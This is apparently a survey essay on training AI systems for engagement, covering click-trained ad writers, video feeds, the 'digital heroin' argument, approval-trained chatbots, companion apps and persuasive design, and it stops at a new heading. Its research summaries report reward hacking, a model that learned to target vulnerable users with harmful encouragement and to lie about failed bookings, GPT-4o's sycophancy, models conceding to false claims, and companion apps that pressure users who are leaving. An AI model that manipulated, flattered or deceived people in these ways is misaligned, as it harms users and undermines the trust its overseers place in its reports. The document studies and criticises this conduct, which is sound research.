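Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, used TRIBE v2 to predict how well people remember short videos. In one collection of 820 clips, predicted brain activity did better than the model's own visual features, with a correlation of 0.415 compared with 0.368. In another collection of 499 clips it did worse, at 0.544 compared with 0.594, although Rodrigues had expected it to do better. Predicted brain activity may therefore be useful for some material, but a developer couldn't assume so without testing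 it.

### What would reverse the finding

The most direct test would use a model that predicts activity in the accumbens. d'Ascoli and colleagues report predictions for eight deep brain structures, including the accumbens, although these predictions were two to three times less accurate than those for the cortex. Researchers could use such a model to score a mixture of successful and unsuccessful videos, then compare the scores with records of when viewers stopped watching. They would need a larger sample, because the results varied so much between videos that an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.058 would require about 250 videos.

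The simulated brain's scores would also have to predict viewing better than both loudness and the visual features that went into the model to show that the simulation adds anything. That result would be good evidence that simulated brain activity can forecast viewing. A further experiment, using clips generated to raise the score, would be needed to show that raising it increases viewing. A platform that already logs what people watch could skip the brain model and train directly on those records.

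## Adverts and video feeds trained on clicks and viewing time

Meta has trained AdLlama, a text generator that rewrites adverts, on the clicks of Facebook users and released it to advertisers. The training rewarded wording that people were likely to click on. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who all work or have worked for Meta, explain how they built the model and report a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers.

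### How clicks became a reward

AdLlama is part of Meta's software for buying adverts. An advertiser types the text of an advert, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the same advert. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

Meta released the first model for this feature in November 2023. It learned to imitate adverts that a larger language model had rewritten following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A later version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Both models could produce text that looked like a good advert, but neither was trained on data about which adverts people clicked.

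Meta already had data on which advert texts drew more clicks. Advertisers had often tested several texts written by people for one advert while keeping the picture, title and audience the same. Any difference in click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, therefore came from the text or from chance. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of these texts and marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as the winner.

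They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that the first text beats the second:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting click rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

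On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If scores and click rates both follow normal distributions, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. By the earlier arithmetic, the best-scoring of 10,000 texts would be near the 80th percentile of actual click rates. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because the click rates used to check the model are noisy. A text shown 2,000 times, the minimum for inclusion, gets about 60 clicks at typical rates, and chance often changes that number by an eighth.

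Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref) − α length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text and y is the model's version. The second term is the usual penalty for drift, here away from the imitation model, and the third penalises length, because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

Reward hacking appeared here too. The score kept rising with further training, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

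### What happened in the live test

From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to the better of the two imitation models. They counted clicks on adverts that appeared in Facebook's mobile feed and asked for an action, such as a purchase or a subscription.

| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | 3.1% | 3.3% |
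| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% |
| Text versions created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

The adjusted figures amount to a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. That is roughly two extra clicks per 1,000 showings of an advert. No user would notice this, but over a billion showings it would add about two million clicks.

The study compared AdLlama with a weaker model, so it can't show how AdLlama compares with a good human copywriter. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text versions without creating more adverts. This gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that rather than from better wording.

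Jiang and colleagues also don't report whether the people who clicked bought more, regretted their purchases or found the adverts misleading. They use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady training signal. The test shows that training on behaviour can change behaviour. But an advert can attract clicks by describing a product clearly or by exaggerating, so the extra clicks are not evidence of manipulation or harm.

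Two features of AdLlama limit the risk. It learned from the pooled reactions of thousands of people to each text, so its texts are written for a crowd and not tailored to one person's weaknesses. An advertiser must also select each text before anyone else sees it. Jiang and colleagues trained the model only once, on old adverts, but they suggest that future versions could learn repeatedly from the results of their own texts. Such a model could produce kinds of advert that no human had tried.

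*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes applying the method to pictures. A reward model learns which product images shoppers click, and reinforcement learning then tunes an image generator to raise the reward model's score. For video, the adverts described in *NextAds*, which would change from one showing to the next, are still a proposal.

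### The "digital heroin" argument

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* (Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) argues that video generators could become far more compelling than today's feeds. The argument has four main premises.

1. Short-video feeds, which only rank existing clips, already lead to compulsive use.
2. Generators will soon make video quickly enough to respond to a viewer within seconds.
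3. They will be able to use the viewer's behaviour, perhaps including pauses, rewinds and gaze, to fit the next clip to that person.
4. Companies that profit from attention will use these systems to maximise engagement.

Khraishi and colleagues conclude that generated video could become a kind of "digital heroin", with adolescents at particular risk. They want governments to control it much like addictive substances, especially for minors. Their position paper draws on clinical observations of social media use and research on dopamine.

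Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument a few months earlier, after Google released its Veo 3 video generator. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes him calling the existing arrangement, in which creators learn what people like and algorithms rank the results, "a very, very poor optimizer". With a neural network, by contrast, a developer can calculate how each internal weight affects the output and adjust all the weights to improve a score, such as engagement, purchases after an advert, or how far the viewer's pupils widen. Karpathy adds that searching for better prompts, without changing the generator, might be powerful enough.

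A developer can calculate how a generator's weights affect the pixels it produces, but finding out how those pixels affect a person takes a model of the person's reaction, like AdLlama's reward model, or a great many trials on real people. The quality of that model probably limits the system more than the generator's power does. Meta had data on about 5.5 million advert texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, but its reward model picked the better of two texts only 57% of the time.

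Pupil size would be a particularly poor target. A generator trained to widen pupils might discover that dark scenes work very well.

### Speed and cost

Some systems already generate video fast enough that they could change a clip while someone was watching it. Researchers have generated video at 23 frames a second on a single chip, almost the 24 frames a second of cinema film.

But at that speed, one chip can serve only one viewer, with no time to make several clips and choose the best. To show each viewer the best of 100 clips, a platform would need about 100 chips per viewer, plus a model to score the clips. Training the generator in advance avoids most of this work because its first attempts then score higher.

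Commercial video generation was expensive when the argument first attracted attention. *fun with veo 3 and media generation* gives Veo 3's price at its 2025 launch as $45 a minute with sound, or $6 for an eight-second clip. At that price, an hour of video made for one person would have cost $2,700, and generating 10,000 clips to search through would have cost $60,000. Prices for generated media can fall quickly, and a platform that owns its generator doesn't pay the retail price. These figures therefore mainly explain why nobody started with individually generated feeds.

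The cost per viewer is much lower if many people watch the same clip. A $60,000 search for a clip that ten million people watch costs 0.6 cents per viewer. A platform therefore has good reason to optimise clips for groups of similar people first, and to let its existing ranking system choose between them.

### Feedback from viewers

Short-video apps already log how long people watch each clip. Viewing time is more informative than clicks because people often watch for some time without touching the screen. Someone who watches eight-second clips for an hour gives the platform 450 viewing times.

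One viewer's data is plenty for choosing among known types of clip, but very little for training a video generator from scratch. It would be more practical to train one generator on everybody's reactions and give it a description of each viewer, such as their recent history. The same model could then produce different clips for different people.

It isn't publicly known whether any platform trains its video generator on individual viewers' reactions, such as how long they watch. Meta is well placed to do so because it owns several of the largest feeds, has already used clicks to train AdLlama, and announced its own video generator in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* in July 2026. The image generator announced with it can draw on Instagram for social context.

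### Incentives

Companies have an incentive to increase viewing. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. It also reported that time spent watching video on Instagram had risen by more than 30% in a year, and that Reels, its short-video format, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $50 billion a year. Meta expected its recommendation systems to become more valuable as AI-made content grew.

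In 2026, Meta again linked improved recommendations on Instagram to more time spent there, according to *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026).

These gains came from ranking, so they support the worry that platforms pursue viewing time, but they don't show that generated clips keep people watching longer. A company also has less reason to pay for generated clips if it can still add several percent to viewing time by ranking the clips that creators supply for free.

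### Sora and Vibes

OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI-made video in September 2025. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes OpenAI's app, Sora, as an attempt to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

Sora had 100,000 downloads on its first day, when people still needed an invitation, and over a million soon afterwards, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). By January 2026, it had dropped out of the 100 most popular apps on Apple's US store. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the company planned to end access through the app and website on April 26 and access for outside developers on September 24.

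People's loss of interest was probably not the only reason. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes Sora as unprofitable and says it used a lot of computing power that OpenAI wanted for business products. An app that was cheaper to run might have survived with the same audience. Still, an app as hard to resist as the heroin comparison suggests would not normally fall in the download rankings within four months, although those rankings count new users and don't measure how long existing users stayed.

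Meta's Vibes feed began inside the Meta AI app, where people can scroll through AI-made clips, alter them and share the results. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that in October 2025, management said retention looked good and use was growing every week. Without figures for how many people returned or how long they watched, it is unclear what "good" meant. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reports that Meta was testing a separate Vibes app by February 2026.

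### Plenty of AI music, few listeners

There is better data on whether people choose AI content in music. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Many of those streams may not come from real listeners, since Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% of current streams of AI tracks were also fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music would make up only 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

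Making content cheaply is not enough to attract an audience. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their share of streams. Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of all streams also understates its popularity relative to other new music, because most new human-made tracks find few listeners too.

More importantly for the "digital heroin" argument, most of these tracks were probably made by someone who typed a prompt and uploaded the result, without any training on listeners' reactions. Deezer's figures therefore count against the idea that AI content is irresistible in itself, but they are weak evidence about content that a platform has optimised over many rounds and then promoted. AdLlama is better evidence on that point, and its gain was real but small.

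### Evidence on compulsive viewing

The argument also assumes that existing feeds already cause compulsive use. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for signs of this in two sets of viewing logs. The first covers about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a mobile video platform. The second comes from 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou, almost all of whom had seen nearly all of the same 3,327 videos.

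In economic theories of addiction, consuming something now makes a person value it more later. Xu and colleagues express this as

p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T represents earlier viewing in the same session. The first two terms describe ordinary enjoyment that grows and then tires. The last describes the effect of the past. If w is above zero, earlier viewing makes further viewing more valuable, and Xu and colleagues call this addiction.

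They found a positive w in both datasets. The value of watching rose, peaked after an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, and then fell as people tired. On an app that mixes text and video, the rising phase lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. They found almost no such pattern on a shopping site. People who watched few videos had a w close to zero, while the heaviest viewers had a moderate w and a long rising phase.

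"Addiction" is a strong word for this result, although the difference between short videos and shopping is interesting. Nobody asked the users what they enjoyed. The value p is the estimated chance of a click plus the fraction of the video watched, so it is calculated from the same behaviour the model is meant to explain. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a viewer who is happily absorbed from one who wants to stop. People might show a similar rise and fall when they listen to an album.

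The measure of earlier viewing also covers a very short period. With the setting Xu and colleagues used, each video in the sum counts for a tenth as much as the one next to it, so T depends almost entirely on a single video and does not measure the accumulated effect of months of use.

The claim that younger people are more prone to addiction is weaker still. The reported figures are 35.9% for young users, 34.1% for middle-aged users and 30.0% for older ones. These add up to 100%, so they seem to be each age group's share of the addicted users. Without knowing how many people of each age were in the sample, we can't tell whose risk is higher.

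Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate viewers and tested two ranking methods that mix in more varied and less popular videos. In the simulation, the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. However, they used their addiction model both to train the imitation and to judge the result. Real viewers might have stopped earlier because they liked the videos less.

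Xu and colleagues end the paper by suggesting that platforms could use their simulator to find the point at which adult users tire of similar videos, and schedule content to keep them coming back without burning out. This use could prolong the compulsive viewing that the simulator is meant to reduce.

### Experiments on self-control

A better way to detect unwanted use is to see whether people limit themselves when they get the chance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that did this with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants received payments to use social media less for a few weeks, and they continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

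The researchers gave other participants an app that let them limit their future screen time. Use of the targeted apps fell by about 16%. People content with their viewing would have no reason to set a limit, so this is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to. Participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that people would choose the rest even with perfect self-control. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it seems more useful than anything viewing logs alone can provide. The experiment predates AI video feeds and did not compare different kinds of content.

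A similar experiment could test the "digital heroin" argument directly. Researchers would randomly give people a normal feed, a feed of ordinary generated clips, or a feed from a generator trained on viewing time, and offer everyone a tool to limit their own use. If people with the trained generator's feed watched longer and were also more eager to limit their use, that would be strong evidence for Khraishi and colleagues' argument. If they watched longer but didn't want limits, the generator might just be making better videos.

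### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction. In *Friction by Design*, Whitmire (2025) argues that talk of phone addiction treats ordinary users as ill. Whitmire prefers the term "normative dissociation", a state of passive, unintentional absorption, and blames interfaces that exploit it. This state resembles a much milder form of the machine zone that Schüll's gamblers sought.

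Others defend the word "addictive". *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026) argues that there is strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties, but acknowledges that the science isn't settled and that some researchers prefer "problematic use". Its examples are mostly about chatbots, such as emotional dependence on AI companions and the loss of real friends. Gad el Rab (2026), writing for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reviews research on "digital addiction" and "addictive design" in social networks and emphasises the role of design.

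Part of the disagreement comes from defining "addictive" differently. For an economist, a good is addictive if past use increases the desire for it. The researcher in Claims Journal also requires harm to the user. Xu and colleagues' viewers may meet the first definition, but we can't tell from their data whether any of them meet the second. Allcott and colleagues instead measured the gap between how much people use an app and how much they would like to use it.

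Comparing video to heroin goes further than these findings support. Heroin causes physical withdrawal and can kill by overdose, and neither the viewing logs nor the self-control experiment shows anything similar. The milder claim that many people spend more time on feeds than they want to has good experimental support. It would justify giving users effective ways to limit themselves, whether or not doctors recognise a disorder.

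## Chatbots trained on user approval, and companion apps

Chatbot users often show directly whether they like a reply, by pressing a thumbs-up or a heart, arguing, saying thank you, or coming back the next day. Developers can train on these reactions, much as Meta trained its advert writer on clicks. But a chatbot's replies also depend on what the person has written, so training can teach it to please different people in different ways.

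### How approval enters training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant on heart reactions. Users leave a heart on about one reply in 1,000. The researchers assembled a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained the chatbot on scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the researchers varied the weight for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

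| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

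People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. In one example, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval therefore doesn't always keep people talking, and its effect depends on when and why they give approval.

Users can also approve of a reply that doesn't help them. They usually react before they can tell whether advice works, and they may not know enough to spot a mistake. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal.

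### Training on continued use

Meta has also tuned companion characters for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Two other models helped select replies for training. One predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and the other predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up.

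In one-week randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. One version failed through reward hacking. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but active users used it 2.9% less. The tests measured use, which may rise because a character helps people or because they find it hard to leave.

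*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes research on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The researchers built a model that predicts 39 user behaviours, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within a few days. They then tried different objectives in simulated conversations.

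Rewarding predicted return visits directly worked poorly, because the predictions barely differed from one possible reply to another. Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the increase in return visits achieved by rewarding a balanced mixture of 26 signals. But when the objective favoured agreement and other signs of warmth towards the chatbot, the simulated users wrote shorter messages. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to their disclosing less. A company that tracked only return visits and distress could easily conclude that a chatbot was providing good therapy when it was only agreeing with its users.

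Rewarding long messages caused a different problem by drawing out rumination and distress. Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, trained the version they released on a balanced mixture. They report that it increased both return visits and signs of therapeutic progress among real users, and they argue that people have to come back to benefit.

### What models learned from simulated users

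Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After every round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rest, until approval stopped rising.

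At first, every simulated user was willing to approve of harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted it to. Because customers couldn't see booking errors, it told them that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users respond positively to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the available information about them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

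Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval by a among easily influenced users, who make up a share q of the total, and lowers it by b among everyone else. A model that treats all users alike gains only if

qa > (1 − q)b

If q is 2%, a model that treats everyone the same way gains from manipulation only if a is more than 49 times b. But a model that can distinguish the two groups gains qa and loses nothing, so training rewards targeting however small the group is. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person rating it.

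The researchers tried two main fixes. First, they mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on published tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Those tests were already unreliable here, since the harmful model scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were easily influenced.

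The second fix was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The researchers also told the model that those users were gullible or dependent, but got similar results without doing so. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce targeted manipulation if a few users reward it, but it can't show how many real users would reward it.

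### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

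Users complained that ChatGPT had become too eager to please. OpenAI said the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

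OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the favourable ratings. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests.

This is the best real example of user approval diverging from user benefit, because users' ratings supported a release that the company soon judged unsafe. The cause is uncertain, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also gave no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, so the size of any harm is unknown.

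### How leading models compare

Tests of sycophancy have become more demanding since then. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. Each conversation started from one of 200 questions, 100 containing a false assumption and 100 containing a stereotype. The table shows how often each chatbot ended up asserting the user's mistake as true.

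| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, which may have affected its own result. A human checker reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 88% of them.

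Twenty-five turns is a severe test because few people argue with a chatbot for that long, though someone with a fixed false belief might. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct answer there in 50 to 89% of the analysed replies in which the model gave in, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions more often than other kinds of argument did.

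OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for the 2.0 generation to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. The increase was statistically clear but small.

Results can also depend on how testers reach the model, so a test run through the API that outside developers use may not reflect what the public sees in the ordinary chat interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from the two, using prompts that include 1,000 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

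### What companion apps say to people who are leaving

Companion apps offer characters that act as friends, partners or confidants. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or adverts, so longer use tends to bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps replied when users said goodbye.

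The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss out on something.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
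| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the other apps' attempts to keep users came from training on engagement, from written instructions or from the model's imitation of human drama. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be clingy.

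To find out whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion hinted that it had more to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other kinds of pressure kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained much of the extra writing after the other kinds of pressure. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after the pressure, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

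These behavioural results are strong, and they fit the definition of manipulation well because the replies worked against a wish the person had just expressed. But the experimenters had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. The largest effect was also less than a minute and a half in a single conversation, and it is unknown whether such replies add up to hours over months of use.

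People were more likely to say they would quit an app when its pressure was obvious. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that pretended to hold the user back physically. After the hint, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. The hint, the most effective tactic, was therefore among the least likely to drive users away, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it. These were only stated intentions, however, and real users might put up with more or less.

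### Loneliness and dependence

Companion apps can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues report that in their earlier studies, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one of those studies, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether people start to neglect their friends.

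Longer trials have compared companions with other pastimes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people were randomly assigned to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. It tested whether regular use of the chatbot would help or harm their relationships with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people and reports that, four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

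That result is evidence against treating companion apps as addictive for everyone. But a trial of this size could miss a serious effect on a small minority, and that minority matters most if a chatbot behaves like the model Williams and colleagues trained. People who use a companion because a researcher asked them to may also become less attached than people who seek one out.

Studies of people who chose to use these apps are more worrying but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with other people. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for this. People may also have turned to the chatbot more because their friendships were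 already fading.

The same person can benefit from a companion chatbot and become dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes earlier research that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. They would count as successes in a survey that measured only loneliness. The self-control experiments on social media suggest a better test, which is to offer companion chatbot users a way to limit their own use and see how many take it.

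### Sexual content

Sexual chatbots and generated sexual images are the clearest examples of content made to cause arousal, in this case sexual arousal. Most adults who use them want that effect, just as most people who watch horror films want to be scared. The main concerns are access by minors and emotional dependence. Generated sexual images of real people are a separate problem because they can harm the person shown, regardless of how the viewer feels.

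OpenAI said it was considering erotic content for adults, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the company had repeatedly postponed the plan and had no launch date. ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests at that point. OpenAI had made the plan conditional on being able to check users' ages and keep minors out.

OpenAI already uses age estimates to restrict what teenagers can do. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which limits romantic and sexual conversations for users aged 13 to 17. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the company applies it to every user it can detect is under 18, and that the chatbot avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. A teenager mistaken for an adult would not get these protections. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising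 a more age-appropriate chatbot*, cites a 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which more than 70% of American teenagers had used AI chatbots for companionship and half used them regularly.

Removing sexual content can also hurt people who have become attached to a companion. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions that De Freitas and colleagues compare to grief. These reactions show how strong the attachment can be, but not whether the sexual conversations had been good or bad for those users.

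The companion trials measured loneliness, relationships and habits, and Meta's tests measured reactions and use, but neither isolated the effect of sexual conversation. A better study would randomly assign adults who already use companion apps to versions with and without sexual content, then track their loneliness, spending, time with partners and friends, and whether they wanted to use the apps less. Researchers could not ethically run that experiment on teenagers, so evidence about them will have to come from surveys and from comparing users before and after companies change their rules.

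## Persuasive technology and dark patterns

Companies designed software to change people's behaviour long before they could train a chatbot on users' approval. People designed these older tactics by hand, so researchers can test each one separately and measure how much it changes what users do.

### Fogg's persuasive computers

BJ Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford University, introduced the study of persuasive computers in 1997. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to change or reinforce what people do, feel or think. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas doesn't persuade them. Machines have no intentions either, so Fogg counts a computer as persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or choose to use it intend it to influence someone. A video generator trained on viewing time would seem to qualify, because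 its operators want people to watch more, even if nobody planned any particular clip.

Most of Fogg's examples were benign. One was a heart-rate monitor that sounded an alarm when the wearer's pulse left a chosen range, which is a simple closed loop with a set point. But Fogg also listed ethically questionable products, including a computerised slot machine that used animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. The manufacturer and casino would gain, while players would lose money and time. Fogg urged designers to avoid deception and respect privacy, and thought researchers had a duty to expose harmful products.

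Fogg's best-known idea, the Fogg Behavior Model of 2007, holds that a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Someone who is only slightly hungry may still order a pizza if a notification arrives and the order takes one tap. A designer who wants more orders can therefore make ordering easier without making anyone hungrier. The model is a useful checklist, but it doesn't predict how much a given change will affect behaviour, and it can explain almost any behaviour after it happens.

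MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google or to found start-ups. That shows how his ideas could have reached the industry, but not which products came from them.

In 2006, Fogg also warned the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, about future persuasive technologies. According to the Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab, which Fogg directed, the warning covered "persuasion profiles", or records of which tactics work on a particular person. In 2009, Fogg moved his research away from persuasive technology, particularly towards health habits. The lab, now called the Stanford Behavior Design Lab, asks designers to help people do what they already want to do.

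### The hook model

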